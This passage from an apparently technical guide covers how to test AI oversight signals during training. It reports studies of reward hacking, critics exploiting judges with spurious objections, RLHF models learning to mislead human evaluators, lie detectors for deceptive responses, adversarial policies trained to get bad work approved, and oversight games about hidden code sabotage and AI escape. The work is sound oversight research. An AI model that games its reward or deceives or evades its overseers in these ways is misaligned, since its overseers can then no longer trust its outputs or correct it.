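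Its MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a low level still slows learning. Two overseers with equal scores before training could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are, and only measuring them repeatedly during training would show the difference.

Checking the reward on held-out problems doesn't solve this, so the tester has to hold out reference labels too. In the baseline, the reward rose on both the held-out and training problems, and the gap between the two was much smaller than with the answer key. This is probably because what convinces a judge on one problem also works on the next, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics.

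#### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques. In early experiments without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues penalised the critic for exceeding the limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. The limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake, so a stricter one may make some valid objections less convincing.

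In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. The two experiments used different models, data and training methods, so it is hard to say why the judge remained reliable in only one of them.

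The two trends Wells and colleagues saw are compatible. Spurious objections lower the judge's true positive rate, which slows the solver's improvement, but the solver can still improve as long as $J$ stays positive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty matters little in itself, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. But if the critic can persuade the judge with almost any objection, the solver has nothing to learn from the judge's decisions.

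Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the judge's responses limited the critic. They froze the solver and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could evidently recognise many of the mistakes, so the harder part was getting the judge to accept a correct objection.

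Other changes to the baseline did not help. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making the policy write its solution in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. Early tests with a critic that was not trained alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. But Kenton and colleagues cite best-of-N experiments by Gould and colleagues (2026) in which adding a critic improved accuracy and optimising it added little, so the evidence on this last point is mixed.

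### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

People can also become less accurate judges of a policy as it trains. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured evaluators' errors before and after RLHF in three set-ups. In the first two, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its answers. These two set-ups used different reward models, one trained on people's ratings of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the third, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed two very simple tests.

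The reference labels came from the QuALITY answer key and a fuller set of tests for each program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges weren't told which model had written the work. Each study used 250 questions, and no judge saw the same question twice.

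| Set-up | Rise in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training in every set-up, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates can't have risen because the model failed different questions. If half of the answers in the first set-up were right, the evaluators' $J$ would have fallen from 0.14 to −0.17, so further training on their verdicts would do harm.

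Wen and colleagues also ruled out some simple explanations. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few careless people didn't cause the result. The evaluators spent as much time on the answers as before, and slightly more on the programs. When they trained models on correct labels instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

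Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the code made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A policy that can't find the answer can raise its reward only by being more convincing. When they fixed the bugs in the set-up with the general reward model and used a newer Llama model, RLHF appeared to improve accuracy greatly instead.

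Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups, and they say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The measured error rates therefore show how much worse evaluators can get when the policy has little chance of becoming more accurate, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. They are also a reason for developers to check before training whether the policy has the information it needs to solve each task, and to remove the tasks where it doesn't.

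### Repeating the measurement and deciding when to stop

The procedure extends the one for scoring an overseer before training.

1. Before training starts, set aside a random sample of prompts on which the policy will never train.
2. At intervals, save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) and sample several new outputs from it for each of these prompts.
3. Score the overseer on these outputs as before training, using new reference labels.
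4. Plot the average reward, the policy's accuracy, and the overseer's $J$ and MCC together.
5. Apply a stopping rule written down before the first checkpoint.

Labels from earlier checkpoints can't replace new ones, because they describe outputs that the policy may no longer produce. The tester can reuse the prompts, though, which keeps their difficulty constant and makes checkpoints easier to compare.

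Unlike $J$, the MCC depends on the share of outputs that are good. If the MCC falls during training while $J$ stays steady, the policy usually has less left to learn. If $J$ falls too, the overseer has become worse at judging the policy's current outputs.

The latest checkpoint may be worth keeping even if $J$ has fallen. In the earlier example of an overseer that always approved one kind of wrong answer, $J$ fell from 0.94 to zero while the share of right answers rose from 20% to 80%. Checking the model's answers against the reference labels shows whether its accuracy rose or fell as $J$ dropped.

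| Reward | J | Accuracy | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Rises | Continue |
| Rises | Falls towards zero | Levels off | Stop and improve the overseer |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | Return to an earlier checkpoint |

The checks should be most frequent early in training. When Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic checker accept near misses, its false positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50 of 500, so a first check at step 100 would have come too late. Scheduling checks by how much the reward or the KL divergence has changed may work better than scheduling them by number of steps, since measurements go out of date sooner when the policy is changing fast.

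Label costs limit how many checks the tester can run. The tester needs about 940 labels to measure $J$ to within 0.10 when half of the outputs are good, assuming eight outputs per prompt and the same correlation between errors as before. Twenty checks would take nearly 19,000 labels. Where experts have to supply the labels, the tester may have to accept wider intervals or check only a few times.

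Repeated checks also produce false alarms. Suppose training stops when $J$ falls below a limit, and a sound overseer has a 5% chance of falling below it at any one check. If the errors at different checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 checks is 64%. Requiring two low results in a row brings that chance below 5%, but delays the response to a real problem by one check.

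Developers have to fix the stopping rule in advance because the people running the training have reasons to continue while the reward is rising. The rule should name the statistic, the limit, how many results past the limit trigger a stop, and the checkpoint to return to. For example, a developer might stop when $J$ is below 0.2 at two consecutive checks, or when accuracy is at least 3 points below its previous best at two consecutive checks. The developer would then return to the last checkpoint before the decline. The right limits depend on how much harm a bad model could do and how precise the labels are.

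Choosing the best checkpoint is another form of best-of-N selection, so the chosen checkpoint's measured accuracy tends to be too high. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest will look about 2.8 points better than it is. That is more than the difference between the two peaks in the debate experiment. Kenton and colleagues used the same samples to find each run's peak and estimate its accuracy, which probably inflated all three peaks somewhat. A tester can avoid this by using one set of labels to choose the checkpoint and another to measure its accuracy.

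### Rewarding a policy for finding the overseer's errors

An ordinary training run reveals only the errors that the policy happens to find. A longer run or a more capable policy may find others. To look for them deliberately, a tester can train a separate policy to seek outputs on which the overseer disagrees with a better reference overseer. If $S$ is the overseer's score, $R$ the reference overseer's score and $\lambda$ the strength of the adversarial incentive, the reward is

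$$S+\lambda\,(S-R)$$

With pass-or-fail verdicts, this gives four possible rewards:

| | Reference overseer approves | Reference overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Overseer rejects | −λ | 0 |

The reward is the same as in ordinary training when the overseer's judgment matches the ground truth. An output that the overseer wrongly approves earns more than one it correctly approves, so the policy gains by finding false positives. If the policy still produces mostly good outputs at a high $\lambda$, errors that it can exploit are probably hard to find. If ordinary training goes well but the adversarial run does not, the overseer has a weakness that ordinary training has not yet reached.

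The tester can also compare oversight methods by raising $\lambda$ in steps and recording the value at which accuracy starts to fall. The method with the higher value leaves fewer errors that the policy can easily exploit. The test works only on tasks that have a better overseer, such as experts, people with more time or an answer key. It also can't find errors that both overseers make, because $S-R$ is then zero. A search that finds no errors is weaker evidence than one that does, since another policy or a longer run might still find some. The resulting policy has learned to get bad work approved, so the tester should keep it isolated and never deploy it.

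Kenton and colleagues ran a milder test, in which they instructed the solver to give wrong answers but left the reward unchanged. Its accuracy started much lower than a normally instructed solver's but eventually reached a similar peak, both with the judge alone and in debate. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The judge performed worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same. These results show that the reward can overcome a bad instruction. They are weaker evidence about a policy that has learned to deceive, and unlike the adversarial reward, this one never favoured wrong answers.

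### Lie detectors in preference training

A lie detector can direct scarce expert attention to the outputs most likely to mislead an ordinary overseer. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this while people or models label data for RLHF, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. The detector is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to estimate whether a response is deceptive. Flagged responses go to an expensive, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one that a plausible lie can fool. The resulting labels train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. Because the detector isn't part of the reward during reinforcement learning, the policy has less opportunity to learn to evade it.

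A detector's true positive rate is the share of deceptive responses it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest responses it flags. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on a dataset that pairs each question with one truthful and one deceptive response. At a true positive rate of 99%, the rate of undetected deception after training fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The trends were less clear at true positive rates below 80%.

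Activations in larger models separate honest and deceptive responses more cleanly, but larger policies might also exploit the remaining labelling errors more effectively. The first effect seems to have been stronger in these experiments. But even with a detector that missed only 1% of the deceptive responses in the training data, the largest model had a 14% rate of undetected deception after training, so the detector's error rate before training was a poor guide to how much deception it would miss afterwards.

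The method depends heavily on which dataset the detector was trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their detectors to catch 90% of deceptive responses. A detector trained on the same dataset had a false positive rate of 0.3% for a Llama model and 1.9% for a Qwen model. For detectors trained on other datasets, the rate was 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Out of 10,000 honest responses from the Qwen model, the trusted labeller would then have to review at least 4,300 instead of 190.

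A simpler version rejects every flagged response, so it needs no trusted labeller during training. It worked almost as well when false positives were rare. When they are common, it would penalise a large share of honest responses, so doing without the labeller depends on having a well-matched detector.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on text written by other models, then applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own responses. When set to catch most of the untruthful responses, it also flagged more than half of the truthful ones. Training it on the model's own responses reduced these false positives. A detector can therefore become less accurate as the policy's outputs change, so it needs the same repeated checks as any other overseer.

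Lies in the dataset are also easier to catch than lies in real oversight in one respect, because each one contradicts something in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues say a monitor reading the text alone would do better than their detector on this dataset. They didn't test models that reason at length before answering.

Detectors may also miss errors that arise during training without being planted. A similar classifier had identified flawed programs almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993, when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them. When Wen and colleagues tested it on wrong programs from their own RLHF model, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the model didn't represent those programs as wrong, so there was no lie to detect. Anyone who plans to rely on a detector should therefore test it on mistakes that the current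 policy makes under the real reward.

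## Training on the signal and attributing the gain

The most direct test of a signal is to train a model on it, then score the model against reference labels to see whether it improved. But an improvement doesn't prove that the signal caused it. Some models get better at mathematics even when their rewards are random, so a tester also needs runs that differ from the main run only in the reward.

### Students that outperform their teachers

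Most work on this question builds on experiments by Burns and colleagues, who trained a large model (the student) on labels from a small one (the teacher). The student became more accurate than its teacher, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation. This happened for almost every pairing of teacher and student, but the share of the performance gap that training recovered varied greatly between tasks.

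| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when the models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Changes little |

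The last task, training a reward model for RLHF, is the closest to real oversight. It also had the worst results, which led Burns and colleagues to conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

None of the remedies tested worked in every setting. The loss term that favours confident predictions helped greatly on language tasks when the student was much larger than the teacher, but it did slightly worse than plain training with smaller students. Using a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling examples for the next, helped in chess but brought only small gains on language tasks and none in predicting preferences.

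*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reported a pattern in image recognition similar to the chess results. Training recovered much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's ceiling of 74% when that gap was small, but little when it was large. Recovering much of a small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence that training will recover much of a large gap on another.

### When a student copies its teacher's mistakes

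A student can beat its teacher if it already has most of the knowledge the task requires. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then mainly have to indicate which question to answer, and a moderately accurate teacher can provide such labels.

The student can also learn its teacher's systematic errors, just as a policy can learn an overseer's. If it can't find a pattern in the errors, it can't fit the labels perfectly, and its answers may be closer to the truth than the labels are.

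*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) makes this precise: the student's gain over its teacher is roughly equal to the misfit between them, the disagreement that remains after training. A simple geometric case shows why. Let $w$ be the teacher's labels, $t$ the true values and $s$ the student's predictions, and measure distance by mean squared error. Suppose that the student could represent the truth, that it could also represent any average of two rules it can represent, and that training finds the closest fit to the teacher's labels. Then

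$$\|s-t\|^2 \;\le\; \|w-t\|^2 - \|w-s\|^2.$$

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student flexible enough to reproduce every label has a misfit of zero and the teacher's full error of 0.10. But a badly trained student also disagrees with its teacher, so disagreement alone isn't a good sign.

More training on the teacher's labels can therefore make a student worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy in predicting preferences rise and then fall during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point, as judged by reference labels, would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on this task and 15 more on language tasks.

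To detect copying, a tester can separately measure how often the student agrees with the teacher's right labels and with its wrong ones. Suppose a teacher is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and the student agrees with 95% of its right labels and 60% of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy is then 0.57 + 0.16, or 73%, which is higher than the teacher's even though the student copied most of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

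They also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human teachers. A future model will probably know a lot about how people judge things, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than their students imitated a small model's. Their students had also learned from human text, which already contains good answers to most of these tasks. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human level, so those may be harder to bring out.

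### Weak models as critics

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the weak model a less demanding task than labelling or judging answers. The weak model only suggests how the strong model might improve its answer. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The method keeps a critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. It then trains the strong model, without showing it the critique, to assign each token the same probabilities that it assigned when it could see the critique.

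A 14-billion-parameter model's average score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 61.6% to 68.7% with a critic of about 4 billion parameters. A smaller model's score on 121 held-out science questions from GPQA rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at its best checkpoint, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

The design makes it hard to tell how much the critic contributed. Because the method checks revised answers against the correct ones, reference labels also influence the training. To separate the two effects, a tester could keep this check but have the strong model revise its answers without any critique.

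Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique on untrained models either, but one of their comparisons comes close. They had the 14-billion-parameter model try each question 16 times and counted the question as solved if any answer was right.

| | IFEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Each answer revised with its own critique | 90.8% | 90.4% |
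| All 16 answers revised with one randomly chosen critique | 88.5% | 87.4% |

Over four fifths of the gain on IFEval and about half on GPQA Diamond remained when most answers came with a critique of a different answer to the same question. Those critiques may still have helped, but some of the gain could come from having a second try.

### Better scores from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most serious reason to doubt such gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and scored it on MATH-500. Training with correct rewards raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 78.5%. Accuracy still rose to 70.8% when a coin flip decided each reward, and to 73.5% when they rewarded only answers that matched a wrong answer key.

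A coin flip has a $J$ of zero, so the sign condition predicts no improvement. That prediction was roughly correct for most other model families. OLMo and Llama models improved little with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

#### Clipping in the update rule

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, which the derivation of the sign condition left out. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of outputs, and clipping limits how far these updates can move the policy. Let $R$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy produced the batch. When $R$ is above 1.2, the algorithm ignores rewards that would raise the probability further but still applies those that would lower it. When $R$ is below 0.8, it does the opposite.

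With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel out on average, except where clipping removes one of them. If $\mu$ is the average size of the upward pushes, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}] = \mu\,\nabla R \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } R < 0.8 \\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le R \le 1.2 \\ -1 & \text{if } R > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

The limit affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as its probability rises above 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token can only get the upward push. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

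When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Individual runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved or got worse by chance.

#### Abilities the model already had

Strengthening a model's habit raises its accuracy only if the habit helps it answer correctly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of every Llama and OLMo model tested.

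Using code more often can't explain the whole gain. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, using code 95% of the time would have given an accuracy of only about 59%. Shao and colleagues mention avoiding repetition as another habit that training can strengthen.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the view that random rewards draw on what a model can already do. In its experiments, two versions of an OLMo-2 model received identical outputs and identical random rewards, but one changed more than the other. Training on meaningless strings of tokens also led to sharply different accuracy depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The rewards carried no information about correctness with or without the instruction, so the difference in accuracy must have come from the prompt.

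#### Contamination and other objections

The model may also have seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

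Memorization probably isn't the whole explanation either. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it couldn't have done by reciting answers. But it stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story, so the ability may be closely tied to the benchmark's style.

Gupta and Joshi report that a third group of researchers found the effect of clipping too small to carry a useful signal and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family, which the group attributes to the strength of the model. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

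These explanations partly answer different questions. Clipping is meant to explain how a reward without information can change a policy in a consistent direction, while existing abilities and contamination are meant to explain why that change raises the score. Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis in the first version of their paper and present it as the explanation in the 2026 revision, but it is still disputed. They also warn in the revision that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

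The result for wrong answers needs a different explanation, since those rewards did depend on the output. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that a response at least needed a readable final answer to earn the reward. Some "wrong" answers may also be right. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu in which 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Training entirely on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes gave an average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks that was 9.8 points lower than training on correct labels.

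### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

These experiments show how much the choice of floor affects the performance gap recovered. The table uses MATH-500 results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the ceiling is always the score after training on correct rewards (78.5%). The percentages in the last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | Accuracy | Floor: untrained model (49.4%) | Floor: Python prompt (64.4%) | Floor: random rewards (70.8%) |
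|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model's own most common answer | 76.5% | 93% | 86% | 74% |
| Matches a wrong answer | 73.5% | 83% | 65% | 35% |
| Coin flip | 70.8% | 74% | 45% | 0% |
| Contains an answer in the required format | 63.2% | 47% | −9% | −99% |

With the untrained model as the floor, training on random rewards appears to recover almost three quarters of the gap. That floor shows how much the whole training procedure helped. Using the prompted model as the floor shows whether training did better than prompting alone, and using the run on random rewards shows how much the information in the signal added.

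Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation usually measure the student's gain from the teacher's accuracy, which can overstate the gain if the student was already good. On 60 AIME problems, Jin and colleagues' weak model solved 40%, and their strong model solved 75% with the weak model's critiques. The strong model had solved 71.7% by itself, so the critiques helped it solve only two more problems. Burns and colleagues found that, for many tasks, prompting their largest models with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with training them on correct labels. On those tasks, some of the improvement from training on weak labels may come from knowledge that a simple prompt could also have brought out.

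The untrained model's score depends on how one measures it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what the untrained model gains from a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues report that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt sometimes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score considerably. If a poor prompt lowers the starting score, the measured gain from training includes the model learning to cope with that prompt.

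A ceiling can also be too low, for example if the reference labels contain mistakes or the developer put less effort into tuning that run. If better training on correct rewards had reached 82%, the ratio in the table's first row would fall from 93% to 83% with the untrained model as the floor, and from 74% to 51% with random rewards as the floor. The raw accuracies are therefore worth reporting next to the ratio.

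### The runs a sound test needs

To attribute a gain to the signal, the tester compares the main run with other runs that use the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps.

| Run | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Reference labels as the reward | How much a perfect signal could achieve with this training set-up |
| The overseer's verdicts, shuffled | How much the model improves without information about which outputs are good |
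| Reward for correct format only | How much of the gain comes from answering in the expected form |
| No training, best available prompt | Whether the model needed training at all |

For the shuffled run, the overseer judges the current outputs as usual, and the tester then randomly reassigns each prompt's verdicts among that prompt's outputs. This preserves the share of approvals but makes $J$ within each prompt zero on average. Coin-flip verdicts would change that share, which Shao and colleagues found affects how quickly random rewards work. The tester has to shuffle the total reward, including any penalty for bad formatting.

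The difference between the main run and the shuffled run estimates how much the signal's information contributed. If we use the coin flip as a stand-in for shuffling, training with the reward for matching the model's most common answer gained 27.1 points, of which 5.7 came from information in the reward. Random rewards took longer to work than the others, so stopping the control run early would make the signal's contribution look larger than it is.

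Weak-to-strong experiments would benefit from the same control, with the teacher's labels shuffled across examples. The term that rewards confidence might reinforce the student's existing predictions even if the labels are useless. A shuffled run would show how much of the term's benefit depends on the teacher.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on GPQA questions and tested it on 198 others. It scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after training on correct rewards and 60.3% after training with 30% of the groups' rewards inverted. Either the model tolerates this much noise or it would have gained about six points from almost any reward. Distinguishing the two would require a control run without useful rewards, which the experiment lacked. Plesner and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and ran each setting once.

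Testing at least two model families is necessary because the effect of random rewards differs so much between families. One should be a family that the shuffled run changes little, since its gains are easier to interpret. A signal that helps only Qwen models may be bringing out a behavior that other models lack.

The test questions should be new to the models, preferably written after their training data ended. Where that isn't possible, the tester can check for earlier exposure by seeing whether a model completes each question from its first 60%. Some tests should also cover subjects other than the one used in training, because the training can lower scores there too. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which training a small Llama model on noisy mathematics rewards lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

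Repeatedly tuning a method on the same tests can also inflate its results. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times while improving them, so they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

Several runs with different random seeds show how much of a difference is due to chance. In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, final scores under the same settings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that much variation, three runs per reward give a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points for the difference between two rewards, and six runs give about ±1.9.

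One of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so testing three rewards on two model families with six seeds each would take 36 runs and about 6,900 GPU-hours. If that is too much compute, it makes sense to use most of the seeds for the main run and the shuffled run, because the difference between them is usually the smallest and matters most. The run on reference labels often needs fewer seeds, unless its score is close to the floor.

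## Checking a signal when no one has the answers

Every test described so far compares the overseer's verdicts with reference labels. Nobody can supply those labels for the hardest tasks, so a developer who wants to train on such tasks needs indirect evidence that the signal tracks the truth. This evidence can come from easier tasks, patterns among the answers, a proof about the oversight method, or what happens after people use the output. All of it depends on assumptions that the tester has to defend separately.

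### Extrapolating from weaker models

A sandwiching experiment shows how well an overseer copes with one gap in ability. Measuring several gaps gives a trend, which the tester can extend to policies that nobody can check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with four games in which one language model plays the overseer and another tries to defeat it. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. An overseer with rating $E_O$ beats an opponent with rating $E_P$ with probability

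$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_P-E_O)/400}}$$

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, measured by the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means users would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

Engels and colleagues used the lines to study oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer is 200 points better at a game than an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If the strongest model is 500 points more capable than the trusted one, overseeing it directly works 15% of the time. With one model in between, each stage works 43% of the time, and both work 18% of the time. With two models in between, each stage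 works 55% of the time, but all three work only 16% of the time.

The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group through discussion and votes | Overseer | 13.5% |
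| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right half of the time, so a judge who is right 51.7% of the time has a $J$ of only 0.03. In the other games, an overseer that acts at random almost never wins. Debate's much higher success rate therefore doesn't show that it works better.

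These figures assume straight-line trends, but there are reasons to expect the real relationships to curve. Engels and colleagues tested their approach on a simple counting game and found that skill was flat among weak models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the best strategy. Their estimates for the four oversight games assume no levelling off. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write sabotage that worked, but they didn't hide it any better. The gains from writing working sabotage should level off once nearly all of it works. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive, and training might produce different tactics.

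A tester could apply the same idea to $J$, but the uncertainty grows quickly with distance from the measured gaps. Suppose that $J$ is 0.60 when policy and overseer are equally capable, 0.50 at a gap of 100 points and 0.40 at 200 points, each measured to within 0.10. A straight line fitted to these values gives 0.20 at 400 points, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.42. Even if the relationship is linear, the tester couldn't tell from these measurements whether training at that gap would improve the policy or harm it.

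### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction, a method from research on crowdsourcing, needs no labels at all. It rewards an answer for helping someone predict what others will answer. The idea is that honest answers to the same question all depend on the truth, so each carries information about the rest. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely another model's answer $B$ is, both before and after reading the answer $A$ that the tester wants to score:

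$$\text{score}(A) = \log P(B \mid A) - \log P(B)$$

Suppose that two models answer yes-or-no questions, that yes and no are equally common, and that each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They then agree on 68% of questions. If the predictor knows this, an answer of yes raises its estimate that the other model also says yes from 0.5 to 0.68. When the other model does say yes, the score is ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, and when it says no, the score is ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45. The average depends on what the first model does:

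| First model's behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gives its honest answer | +0.07 |
| Answers at random | −0.07 |
| Gives the opposite of what it believes | −0.21 |

A model does best here by answering honestly, as long as the other model is honest. Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. If all the models share the same expectations about one another's answers, no model gains by being the only one to deviate from honest answering. Honest answering is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward.

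But the models can score just as well in another equilibrium. If both models in the example always reverse their answers, they still agree 68% of the time and average +0.07. Shared mistakes are a more practical problem. If both models are right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question. A predictor that accounts for this gives each answer a score of 0.69, about ten times as much as before, although the answers are no more accurate. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a high score may reflect similar training as much as truth.

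#### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each pair ranked by peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

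The result shows that the signal can restore knowledge a model already had. When Qiu and colleagues trained an ordinary Llama model the same way, its accuracy changed little. Three of the four models that supplied answers for scoring were also honest, so a false answer was usually scored on how well it predicted true ones.

In a test of whether scores could separate honest answers from deliberately deceptive ones, peer prediction surprisingly worked better as the gap in ability between the answering models and the predictor grew. It still worked when the answering models were more than 100 times larger than the predictor, while ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable predictor can often work out the other model's answer by itself, so reading the first answer changes little. A weak predictor has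 to depend on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more.

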